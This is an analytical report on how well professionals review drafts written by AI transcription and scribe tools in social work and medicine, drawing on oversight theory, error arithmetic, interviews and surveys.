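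Some omissions are also a matter of judgement, because two good doctors may disagree about whether a detail belongs in the note. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* tested a related tool and found six omissions and one fabrication in fifty drafts. Of 36 notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same items, so the missing details may not have mattered much. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, which a reviewer can be certain is wrong, and five of the six doctors removed it.

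### Four conditions for effective review

Sterz and colleagues, whose team combines law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective in this role if and only if she meets four conditions:

- *causal power*, meaning that she can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- *epistemic access*, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to see a risk and what to do about it;
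- *self-control*, meaning that she can choose an action and carry it through;
- *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to do the job properly.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. Effectiveness is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This explains how a review can fail without anyone being to blame, or through the reviewer's own fault.

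A professional checking a draft has plenty of causal power over the draft, but far less over the tool itself. She can correct any sentence, refuse to sign or write the note herself. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, but they do count real options that are unattractive. Writing up a visit from scratch at eight in the evening therefore counts, because she could do it.

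Epistemic access is usually the weak point, and it varies by error. A social worker who was in the room can spot an invented disclosure, but may need audio that the council has deleted to catch a misheard word. Expertise helps, since a doctor will spot an impossible dose, and so does training that shows people the system's actual mistakes. A social worker can therefore be fully responsible for one false sentence in a record and hardly responsible for another.

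Self-control depends on working conditions as well as willpower, and some conditions would defeat most people. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Reviewing the tenth draft of the day is a little like that. In their scheme, exhaustion weakens self-control, knowledge and motivation, while time pressure mainly threatens knowledge and causal power, because a hurried reviewer may be unable to find out what she needs or act on it.

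Reviewers can't be assumed to have fitting intentions. Nearly all social workers want an accurate record, but they also want to finish work, which the tool was supposed to let them do. Sterz and colleagues call such tensions role conflicts. Their example is a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfair selection. A professional with an AI transcription tool has to check the draft, but she also gains the most from not checking it. Holding her accountable may make her more careful, but it can also backfire. For instance, if she has to file a report whenever she overrules the software, she may avoid overruling it to save herself the trouble.

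Employers can influence all four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links them to features of a good job, such as autonomy, mastery and engaging work. It also matters whether reviewers think they have a choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash. People can feel less responsible than they are, but a reviewer who thinks her check makes no difference has little reason to do it well.

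Taken literally, the definition makes a social worker who never opens the transcript less responsible than a colleague who looked, because she doesn't know what is in it and so lacks sufficient knowledge. That result is wrong, and the obvious fix is to ask what she could have found out with reasonable effort. Somebody then has to decide how much effort is reasonable, which Sterz and colleagues leave open because it depends on the setting.

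### When the nearest person takes the blame

People sometimes blame an operator who failed to meet those conditions through no fault of her own. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, which protects the technology's reputation.

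One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A social worker who checks a draft against a transcript with misheard words can go wrong in the same way.

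The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. American news coverage still concentrated on the crew. Elish notes that US rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Signing off on an AI transcript makes the reviewer responsible in much the same way.

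Elish doesn't think crumple zones form in every automated system. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the rush after a highly publicised accident. On that reasoning, social workers should be fairly safe from blame, since errors in records tend to surface slowly and quietly. But delay could also hurt them, because a council that has deleted the audio may be unable to show that the software made the mistake, whereas investigators could examine the Therac-25's software. Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame and set legal liability aside.

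In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) discuss the legal position of doctors using software that recommends treatments, such as starting a patient with diabetes on insulin. Their term comes from the heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a system. The doctor can accept the recommendation or replace it, but she may not know, for example, that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. If the patient is harmed and sues, the doctor is the easiest target, because a claim against her takes less evidence than proving a defect in the software. Her employer may pay, but only after a finding that she was at fault. *Accidental injustice* (2024), an article in the same journal, calls for law reform to consider pooling the risk.

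The argument fits AI scribes less well because a doctor knows what her patient told her ten minutes ago, whereas she can't see how software arrived at its advice on insulin. Lawton and colleagues themselves say that clinicians should feel more comfortable accepting liability where they have "genuine understanding and agency". Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) extends the concern to scribes because they shape records and clinical reasoning. The organisation defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the answer. Its two worked examples, a wrong dose of the blood thinner warfarin and a missed lung cancer, both involve other kinds of software. The best example for scribes would be a draft that left out something the doctor had no practical way to recover.

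### The case for holding the signer responsible

Professionals were responsible for records typed by others long before AI, which is a strong argument for holding them responsible for records that AI produces. The *Scribe FAQ* from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) quotes National Government Services, a US Medicare contractor, on human scribes: the provider "is responsible for the medical record". Another contractor, CGS (2012), requires the practitioner to sign, date and time a scribe's entry to authenticate it. A doctor who signed a human scribe's note without reading it had no excuse, and it is hard to see why she should have one when software writes the note.

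She was also present, and she has the training to tell a likely finding from an absurd one. Nobody at the vendor was present or has that training. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way.

Records were not especially complete when professionals wrote them alone, either. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, cite a study in which about half of the problems that patients discussed with home care nurses never reached the record. They also cite trial evidence that physicians were more than four times as likely to rate notes "accurate" when a human scribe helped. Because delegating the writing can improve a record, a professional who does it hasn't neglected her duty, though she takes on a different duty to check what was written.

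The comparison with human scribes has limits. National Government Services describes a scribe who "simply records the provider's dictated notes". The doctor has already decided what the note should contain and only has to check that the scribe recorded it correctly. With an AI scribe, the software first selects what goes into the note. Some older systems also had a trained person work on the software's output before it reached the doctor. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied notes that went through both software and professional transcriptionists. A doctor with an AI scribe usually does the transcriptionist's job herself, between patients.

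Precedent is therefore a good reason to make the professional accountable, and generally to blame her for an invented statement she would have spotted by reading the draft. But it is a poor reason to blame her for a misheard word she could not check, or for an omission in the last of ten notes on a day her manager scheduled.

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and it lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for failures to frontline staff. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

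Sterz and colleagues find the evidence more mixed and point to cases where operators did catch a system's errors. The first flaw Green identifies is also less serious for AI transcription, because a social worker heard the conversation that the draft describes, whereas a judge who sees a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending has no first-hand knowledge of the future. Green's demand for evidence still applies, so a council that relies on review to keep its records accurate should know what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

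### How many errors review leaves behind

The errors that review leaves behind are again a simple product:

errors left = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The serious error rate associated with that pilot is 5.3%, so about 400 drafts would contain a serious error if each faulty draft had only one. The catch rates below are hypothetical.

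| Catch rate | Serious errors corrected | Serious errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 380 | 20 |
| 70% | 280 | 120 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 |

A service could say it has a human in the loop in all three cases, but the last leaves ten times as many serious errors as the first. To make up the difference, the vendor would have to cut the error rate from 5.3% to 0.53%.

The error rate and the catch rate also affect each other. Suppose the vendor halves the error rate, cutting serious errors from 400 to 200. If reviewers still catch 70%, they miss 60. But if they come to trust the better tool and their catch rate falls to 40%, they miss 120, as many as before. Such a fall in the catch rate is automation bias, which Bainbridge anticipated in suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

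Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, which would leave 36 of the 400. The multiplication requires independence, meaning that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder than average for the second.

Reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose half of the 400 errors are fabrications and half are omissions, and each reviewer catches 95% of the fabrications and 45% of the omissions. The average catch rate is still 70%.

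| Kind of error | In the drafts | Left after one reviewer | Left after two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 200 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Omissions | 200 | 110 | 60.5 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 61 |

Two reviewers leave about 15% of the errors instead of 9%, even though they work separately. In general, the share that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across errors, which here is 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. For the same average miss rate, the second reviewer catches fewer of the remaining errors when the errors vary more in difficulty.

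A real second reviewer would probably do worse. She wasn't at the visit, so she cannot remember what the draft left out, and a misheard word in the draft will match the transcript she checks it against. If she caught none of the omissions her colleague missed, 110 would remain however many fabrications she found. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there. Bainbridge mentions the problems of human teams where responsibility isn't clearly assigned, and having two people sign one record could easily create such a team. Giving the second reviewer a separate task, such as listening to a sample of recordings, would make her misses more independent of her colleague's.

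### When checking cancels the time saved

Checking takes time, which is what most people hoped to save. For a single record:

net time saved = time to write by hand − time to handle the draft − time to check it

Suppose a social worker needs 45 minutes to write up an hour-long visit by hand, and 5 minutes to start the tool, tidy the draft and copy it into the case system. The tool saves her 40 minutes, minus any time she spends checking the draft.

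| How she checks | Checking time | Net time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Skims the draft | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Compares the main statements with the transcript | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Reads the whole transcript against the draft | 40 minutes | None |
| Replays the full recording | 60 minutes | 20 minutes lost |

A colleague who raves about the tool and one who finds it useless may both be right about their own working day. The margin between time saved and time spent checking is much narrower for doctors, whose notes are shorter. Topaz and colleagues cite one study in which AI scribes saved a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment and another in which they saved 34 seconds per note. If those figures already include the clinicians' usual checking, an extra minute of checking per note would use up more than a third of the first saving and turn the second into a 26-second loss.

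Checking a computer's work can make people perform worse than they would without the computer. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which performance fell when a computer assisted the operators, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A social worker who writes full notes out of distrust and then corrects the AI draft takes on the same kind of extra work.

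Managers can also fill the saved time with other work before reviewers can use it for checking. Topaz and colleagues warn that health organisations may expect clinicians to see more patients because of the promised efficiency. If a council raises caseloads on the assumption that each visit now takes 38 minutes less to write up, it has allowed two minutes for checking, whatever its policy requires. That time pressure may lower the catch rate. Elsayed's (2026) literature review, *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems*, similarly concludes that when notes look "good enough", time pressure can lead clinicians to review them less thoroughly.

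Elsayed recommends a minimum review before sign-off that covers the medication list, the patient's problems, the plan and the important negatives, such as a denied symptom. This directs the reviewer's limited time to the statements most likely to cause harm if wrong. It also helps catch some omissions, since a blank under "medication" is much easier to notice than a missing sentence in a page of fluent prose. It will not help catch the omission of a remark that fits none of the headings, such as the teenage son's comment that he hasn't been sleeping.

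## What interviews show about trust and checking

The calculations in the last section depend on how carefully people check their drafts, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed social workers for *Scribe and prejudice?*, the February 2026 study that Parker's article is about. The interviews show in detail how social workers use and judge the tools, but they show much less about how often the tools make errors.

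### Who took part

Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that the team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools in adult or children's services, but also with senior managers who buy and evaluate technology for councils and specialists from industry and universities. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes all 39 as social workers, which overstates the number of frontline users. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, and the interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on people's legal rights to care.

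The researchers sorted the interviews by theme and reached five findings, which the law firm Browne Jacobson lists. The finding about responsibility and checking is the most relevant here, and the other four help to explain it. Councils adopt the tools because they are short of resources, and mostly evaluate them for efficiency. Staff benefit unevenly, and there is no consensus on where the tools are appropriate.

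Parker's institute planned to work with councils that were already piloting AI transcription tools. Social workers who had tried a tool briefly and gone back to handwritten notes were therefore less likely to take part than those who used one every day. Parker calls the sample small and says the social workers in it were overwhelmingly enthusiastic.

Some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, and some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. "It just changed everything for me," one told the researchers. Another could see four times as many people a month. Staff who are neurodivergent or disabled sometimes found the tools transformative. Others saved two or three minutes here and there. According to Bruff, even the people who benefited most had come across errors. They have good reason to think well of the software, so their complaints deserve more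 weight than complaints from someone who disliked it anyway.

### Everyone accepts responsibility, but checking varies

Parker's institute reports that social workers "assume full responsibility" for the tools, while their views on the tools' reliability and on human review "vary significantly". Nobody seems to have disputed that social workers are responsible. Managers and suppliers told the researchers that checking was the social worker's job, and social workers regarded it as part of their professional ethics.

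Some said they spent about two minutes skimming the draft for glaring errors and pasting it into the council's system. Others checked line by line and took so long that they saved no time. CASCAIDr says the most careful checks took an hour, while Parker mentions people who spent hours.

Everybody accepted responsibility, so accepting it cannot explain why the two-minute checkers differed from the rest. If a council responds to poor checking by reminding staff that they are accountable, it is telling them something they already believe.

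The two-minute check and the hour-long one may also involve different documents. At 240 words a minute, a common estimate for silent reading, a 500-word case note takes about two minutes to read once. A 5,000-word assessment takes about 21 minutes and the 9,000-word transcript of an hour's conversation about 38, so reading both takes about an hour without making any corrections. The person who checked in two minutes may well have read her whole note, though she compared it only with her memory. In the same time, she would read about a tenth of the long assessment.

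### The errors they described

The invented suicidal thoughts have become the study's best-known example, and they are an example of review working. The social worker knew that the client had "at no point" raised the subject and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Had it gone into the case note, she told the researchers, it "could have had implications further on down the road". (The summaries don't give the social worker's sex.)

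Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the legal charity JUSTICE, has since described what could happen if nobody caught such an entry (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). A family court might rely on the entry as evidence that a child is at risk. The parent might say "I didn't say that", and the court would have no recording to check, because some tools delete audio within 30 days as standard. Lefley also points out that a parent who did say it could falsely deny it, knowing that no recording exists. Deletion can therefore harm a careful social worker whose record is right, as well as a parent who was misquoted.

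Some drafts also misspelt names or contained the wrong person's name, and one interviewee described getting "gibberish". Other drafts included things people had said that didn't belong in the record. One interviewee had seen a child's file that contained wrong names or "someone talking about their cat" because a colleague hadn't proofread it properly.

Bruff described documents that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed them to describe parents whose intense arguments were distressing their child. A mention of a cat is probably harmless on its own, but a reader looking for the reason a child was unhappy would have to find it among the small talk. The child may also read the file years later, as an adult trying to understand what happened.

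Several interviewees disliked the language their tools produced. They found it "very academic and very formal", and less person-centred than good practice requires, describing a case more than an individual. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some of these errors are harder to catch than others. Anyone who reads the file can spot the cat, and a manager can spot cold language, but only somebody who was there, or has the audio, can be sure that the client never mentioned suicide. Parker adds a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which even somebody who was there may miss. Each summary may look reasonable by itself, and the pattern would appear only when somebody compared many of them.

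None of these examples is a plain omission, but omissions may still be common, because interviewees can only report errors they noticed.

### Errors in other people's records

None of the interviewees said that AI errors were getting into their own records. They were confident that they caught the errors, but several were worried about ones they had seen in colleagues' work.

Interviewees could report errors in their colleagues' records and none in their own even if everyone were equally careful, so this pattern doesn't show that they were unusually careful or fooling themselves. Suppose each member of a team signs 100 notes a month and misses an error in two of them. She doesn't know about those two, or she would have corrected them. If she also reads 50 of her colleagues' notes, at handovers for instance, she will find one faulty note on average. Everyone in the team can then honestly say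 that they have seen errors in their colleagues' records and none in their own.

Other explanations may also be true. People who volunteer for a study of AI in social work may check more thoroughly than those who don't. Some participants may have kept quiet about mistakes they knew of, since the researchers themselves warn of "professional or legal repercussions" for inaccurate records. Some of the colleagues' errors, which Bruff was careful to call potential AI errors, may not have come from the software, because people misspelt names in case files before AI too.

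A colleague had already reviewed the child's file with the cat in it, so sign-off doesn't catch every error. The interviewee who described the file blamed the colleague's proofreading. That may be fair, but Elish would also predict it, because the colleague is easier to see than the software or the caseload.

A reader who wasn't at the visit will also notice only some of the errors. A wrong name or an irrelevant mention of a pet stands out, but a misheard answer looks like any other answer. People therefore probably see only a fraction of the errors in their colleagues' files.

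### Why people judge the same kind of tool differently

The study directly links how people check to time pressure and awareness of risk. Those who skimmed a draft and pasted it in were often short of time, and the institute attributes inconsistent oversight to people's awareness of risk. The other explanations are inferred from the different ways of working that interviewees described. These plausibly affected their trust and checking, but nobody tested whether they did.

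Time pressure came partly from managers. One wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one, and Bruff heard of others who set a minimum number of people to see each week now that staff had the tool. A social worker said her team was asked "How much time has it saved you?" more often than anything about quality. In a team like that, someone who spends an hour checking looks as if she is using the tool badly. But according to Parker, most interviewees could still decide what to do with the time they saved, so the pressure differed between councils.

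Some practitioners and managers saw "loads and loads of risks" in the tools. Others regarded them as "light-touch" AI and thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. The second view makes sense if the tool only takes dictation, but a text generator can also introduce errors after recording starts. A user who thinks of the tool as a typist will probably look for typing errors, while one who thinks of ChatGPT will look for invented content. This is an inference, but it would explain how two sensible people can read the same draft and judge it differently.

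People can also worry about AI without worrying about accuracy. Social workers raised data protection more often than any other risk, and they mostly trusted the council and the developer to deal with it. Someone who worries mainly about where the recording is stored may call the tool risky and still spend only two minutes checking the draft.

#### How people use the tool

Some social workers relied on the summaries, and some used only the transcript. Others never recorded the family and dictated their notes in the car afterwards. Each way of working leaves the reviewer with a different task. The last column of the table below is an inference from how the tools work.

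| How the social worker uses the tool | Who first decides what matters | What she mainly has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Records the visit and uses the summary | The software | Inventions, omissions, misheard words and wrong speakers |
| Records the visit and writes her own report | The social worker | Misheard words and wrong speakers in the transcript |
| Dictates notes after the visit | The social worker | Whether the text matches what she dictated |

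For someone who dictates in the car, AI transcription is close to having a typist, because there is one speaker and she has just decided what to say. She may be right that a two-minute check is enough, but it would be bad advice for a colleague who records whole visits and relies on the summaries.

The setting can also affect which errors people see. Bruff reported poor output from hospitals and from large families where people shout over each other. According to Lefley, when the audio is poor or contains long silences, a language model helps to fill in what is missing, which makes the text more plausible but also makes fabrication more likely. A social worker who mostly records quiet meetings with other professionals may never see this happen. Many interviewees preferred to use the tools for such meetings because they were uneasy about recording families.

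Accents probably have a similar effect. Interviewees said the tools had trouble with accents and dialect, and the tools can also be less accurate for people who have speech impediments or whose first language is not English. Two social workers in the same office could have opposite opinions of a product because they visit different families.

#### Stakes, training and style

Councils disagree about whether to trust AI transcription when a lot depends on the record. Some ban it from statutory assessments, safeguarding and decisions about whether a person has the mental capacity to choose for herself. Others allow it there as long as the social worker reviews the output and the person consents. Some police forces prohibit it in joint meetings with social workers, while others don't. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* also notes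 inconsistent guidance from regulators.

Individual social workers also set their own limits. Some would not use a tool with a person who has paranoia or schizophrenia, because recording would distress the person. This caution is about the conversation and doesn't show much about how carefully they would check a draft.

Some interviewees felt they had too little training to benefit from the tools. CASCAIDr says the institute wants training to cover invented content, bias, language and consent, for which general digital skills are not enough. The link between training and checking is again an inference, though a fairly safe one, because someone who has never heard that the software can invent a disclosure has no reason to look for one. The government issued guidance on AI in social care in November 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more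 time for care*, 2026), about a year after the interviews ended.

Expectations of style may account for much of the hour. Councils differ in the format, length and detail they want, so a draft that suits one may need rewriting for another. One social worker doubted that a transcript of her casual conversations would be useful to her. The colleague who found her tool's language horrific spent her time making it humane, which matters to the child but doesn't establish whether the facts are right. A person can spend an hour improving a draft's tone and still leave a false statement in it. Someone whose tool already writes the way she does may save that time and check the facts just as well.

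### The favourable account from Dumfries and Galloway

Morgan spoke at the same CELCIS webinar as Bruff on 12 February 2026, the day the study came out. He had once thought AI had no place in such human work, but a demonstration of Magic Notes, made by Beam, changed his mind. The council piloted it in the adult support and protection team, which Morgan chose because its work is complex and required by law, and because it had many vacancies. By his account, staff there saved up to nine hours a week on average. He then offered the tool to the whole service, with compulsory training but no obligation to use it.

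Some other councils exclude AI from this kind of work altogether. Morgan is confident largely because staff must edit every note and copy it across themselves. First-line managers also check records, and the council gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case recording to base its templates on.

Morgan would refuse to use a tool that could enter notes in the case system by itself, a step some other councils are thinking about automating. Bruff heard from people who, like Morgan, believed that keeping the tool separate from the case system leaves room for a proper review.

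Compulsory editing is better than nothing, but it guarantees only that somebody changes the draft. A tired social worker can comply by correcting a name. Morgan calls a wrong name on a formal record "a cardinal sin" and mentions that one common name has at least four spellings, though the published transcript of the talk prints "Neve" every time. Names are worth checking, but they are among the easiest things to check, and a person who has fixed three of them may feel that she has reviewed the note.

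The managers' check has a different weakness. Morgan wants managers to make sure records are personal to the child or family and "don't look as though they've been developed by artificial intelligence". A manager can take out the cat and the clinical language, but like any second reviewer, she cannot tell from the page what the son said about his sleep. Her check may even make later errors harder to find, because a court or a colleague has one less clue that software drafted the record if it no longer reads like AI. Labelling would solve this, since a well-written note can still be marked as AI-drafted.

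The templates make the product very different from the Dictaphone and typist that Morgan compares it to. If he picks the general meeting template, the note includes the weather and whether Liverpool won, while the formal supervision template leaves that small talk out of a note on the same conversation. This is useful and addresses one of the interviewees' complaints. But because the template determines what the software leaves out, the note might also omit a worrying remark that someone makes during a chat about football.

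When an audience member asked whether staff would become complacent as the tools improved, Morgan replied that they can't and shouldn't, and that quality assurance has to be good enough to prevent it. But Bainbridge and later research on automation give reasons to expect complacency even among staff who know they shouldn't become complacent, so a service needs a way to detect it.

Morgan is more convincing about time. He told staff from the first day that the tool was not there to save money, and he rejects using the hours it frees to give social workers more cases. He accepts that new users may have to rewrite some drafts completely and may take as long as if they had written the record themselves. "And that to me is okay," he said. A social worker in Dumfries and Galloway who spends an hour checking therefore has her director's support, which she would not have under a manager who had just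 doubled her visits. Parker's institute also argues that services should protect the time saved so that people can spend it on reviewing.

Morgan also makes a fair point about the notes that AI drafts replace. His own were very detailed when he was newly qualified but became shorter as he got busier. Parker accepts that a responsibly used tool may produce a record as good as or better than one written by an overstretched social worker, even if it makes errors. Neither compares the two kinds of record, so the possibility remains open.

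The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Morgan describes one council that trained everybody and kept caseloads the same, whereas Bruff's team spoke to people in 17 councils, some of which rushed. The institute doubts whether councils know that their records are accurate, and Morgan offers little evidence on that. He reports better wellbeing and more detailed and accurate recordings, and says families trust the tool because they can see it on the table. They can see that it is recording, but not what it later writes. After twelve months of full use, the council will repeat its study of how staff spend their time. That should show whether staff have more time for families, but not whether reviewers are catching errors.

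### What other users report

Beam commissioned its own research on Magic Notes. According to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, practitioners reported that they spent less time on case recording and assessments, engaged better with the people they supported and had better supervision meetings. They also found inaccuracies and assumptions in the summaries, which sometimes took a long time to correct. Readers should discount the praise somewhat because Beam has an interest in it. The complaints are more credible, since they don't serve Beam's interests and agree closely with what the institute's interviewees said about similar tools.

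The cardiology clinic also gave a mixed account of its scribe. But a doctor usually has less to check than a social worker. A consultation may last fifteen minutes and produce a short note, which the doctor can often read before the next patient comes in. A social worker may have to reconstruct an hour's conversation between several people after driving back to the office. So a doctor may be able to check a note in two minutes as well as a social worker does in more time.

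Police officers have an additional difficulty, because the exact words can matter as much as the meaning. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) includes a workshop card on using AI to transcribe victims' calls, statements and interviews. According to the card, accuracy can suffer when a victim is crying, and mistakes are unlikely to be corrected because the officer will not remember the whole conversation and comparing the text with the audio takes very long. The card was a prompt for discussion, so its claims are arguments, not findings. The card's example is Hertfordshire Constabulary, which tried an AI tool that transcribed calls and drafted reports, and has stopped using it.

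Lefley notes that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, in their joint procedure, stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it for a criminal case. An officer can then at least check the transcript against the recording, if she has time. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to develop a comparable standard for the family courts that takes account of privacy and storage costs.

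### Why interviews cannot supply an error rate

Bruff says it is difficult to know how often AI errors occur across the care system, because councils evaluate the tools separately and tend to measure efficiency. Interviews cannot establish the error rate either. Fabricated text came up several times in the study, but that could happen with tools that have very different error rates.

To see the size of the difference, suppose that 30 of the 39 interviewees were regular users and had produced ten drafts a week for six months, or 260 drafts each. Suppose also that they noticed and remembered every serious fabrication.

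| Drafts with a serious fabrication | Chance that a user has met at least one | Users out of 30 with a story to tell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93% | About 28 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | About 7 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% | 1 or 2 |

The interviews can't distinguish a good tool with attentive users from a worse tool with less attentive ones, and a council needs to know which it has. Seven people might describe a fabrication because the tool fabricates at a rate of one in 1,000 and users notice every case, or because it fabricates twice as often and users notice only half.

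Nobody timed the checks, so the figures of two minutes and an hour are the reviewers' own estimates. Someone proud of being thorough may remember a long check more readily than a short one. Researchers would have to give both reviewers the same drafts with known errors to find out whether the hour-long check catches more of them than the two-minute one.

The study also reveals little about the effect on the people in the records, since the institute interviewed those who write, buy and study the records. Surveys would be needed to find out what families and the wider public think, and most of these people would not know about an error in a file they had never read.

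University of Oxford researchers studying AI scribes in general practice plan to observe doctors using the tools and interview both clinicians and patients, then compare notes written by GPs with notes generated by the scribes. Observation can show how long a doctor looks at a draft. Comparing the notes can reveal omissions that neither the doctor nor the patient would have thought to mention in an interview. The GP's own note will have gaps too, so a difference doesn't by itself show which note is wrong.

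## What surveys of professionals and the public show

Interviews can show that one social worker spends two minutes checking and another spends an hour, but a survey is needed to estimate how many work each way. Few surveys have come close. Most ask professionals about AI in general, and someone who trusts ChatGPT to tidy up an email may not trust an AI transcription tool to record what a child said.

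### What professionals think of AI in general

The University of Texas at Austin and the National Association of Social Workers surveyed 1,179 social workers in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* that 63.5% had used AI in their current role. They give no response rate and warn that people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to take part.

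Only 29.1% used AI for clinical documentation, the survey category closest to transcription. That share includes anyone who types rough notes into ChatGPT and asks for a neater version. Of the 337 people who rated AI for this purpose, 71% found it very or extremely useful. Usefulness doesn't measure trust, though, because a draft can save typing and still need correcting. The results don't show how many social workers trust what the tools write, how many check it, or whom they hold accountable. The researchers call social workers "fully accountable" for AI-assisted notes, but this is their interpretation of the profession's code of ethics, not a survey finding.

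Data privacy and security worried 46.5% of respondents, while only 1.4% named incorrect or unreliable AI as a challenge. The second figure may be so low because people had to write that answer in themselves, so it doesn't show that hardly anyone worries about accuracy. The survey also found that 42.1% had no role in decisions about adopting AI at work, so many of the people who would have to answer for a faulty note had no say in choosing the tool.

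Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, did ask about accountability in *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector*. In November 2023, they surveyed 938 people who worked in the NHS, social care, schools, universities and the emergency services. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so there is no response rate in the usual sense. Of the 209 respondents who used generative AI, 61% trusted its outputs, but only 53% said they understood who was accountable for them.

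When asked about AI systems used in their work, 53% of public sector workers who used generative AI agreed with the statement "I understand who is held accountable for outputs made by AI systems". The other 47% includes those who disagreed, neither agreed nor disagreed, or didn't know, so the result doesn't show that nearly half of all public sector workers are unsure who is accountable. Agreement also doesn't show whom respondents considered accountable. One person might have meant herself and another the company behind ChatGPT, and both would count as understanding.

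Most of these users named ChatGPT as their tool, and only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance. The social workers whom the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed mostly used tools their councils had provided and knew that checking was their job, so the uncertainty of 2023 may not carry over to AI transcription. The survey also provides very little evidence about social care, because only about 18 of the 160 respondents in that field (11%) used generative AI.

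In March 2025 the institute ran a larger survey, which included 999 public sector workers in the UK. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55% of them had used generative AI, up from 22%. The real rise is probably smaller, because the 55% appears to include people who had stopped using it, and the survey covered a wider range of jobs. Across the UK, the US, South Africa and the EU, 45% of users worried about accuracy. The researchers report nothing on accountability this time, but only 8% of UK respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI.

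Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (2025) reported that 30% of 861 readers used AI daily, compared with 21% of 713 nine months earlier. Readers chose whether to vote, and the poll covered AI tools of every kind. Their comments are more informative about checking. Keirron Goffe, a social worker for over 20 years, described a tool that changed "the family is now a risk" to "the family is not a risk", an error that someone skimming for glaring mistakes could easily miss.

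### How far doctors trust their scribes

Surveys of doctors who use AI scribes are much more relevant, although some are very small. In *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026) found that six of the 14 emergency physicians who answered their survey (42.9%) believed they could trust their scribe's notes to be accurate. The team had given Microsoft's DAX Copilot to 16 volunteers, chosen at random from applicants in one urban American health system, some months before the survey.

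The response rate of 87.5% is excellent, but the sample is so small that one physician answering differently would have moved the result by seven percentage points. The researchers' margin of error runs from 22% to 69%, so the survey can't show whether most emergency physicians trust the scribe. Of the eight who had used human scribes, six trusted those scribes' notes. This fits the expectation that doctors trust humans more, but with so few people it's weak evidence.

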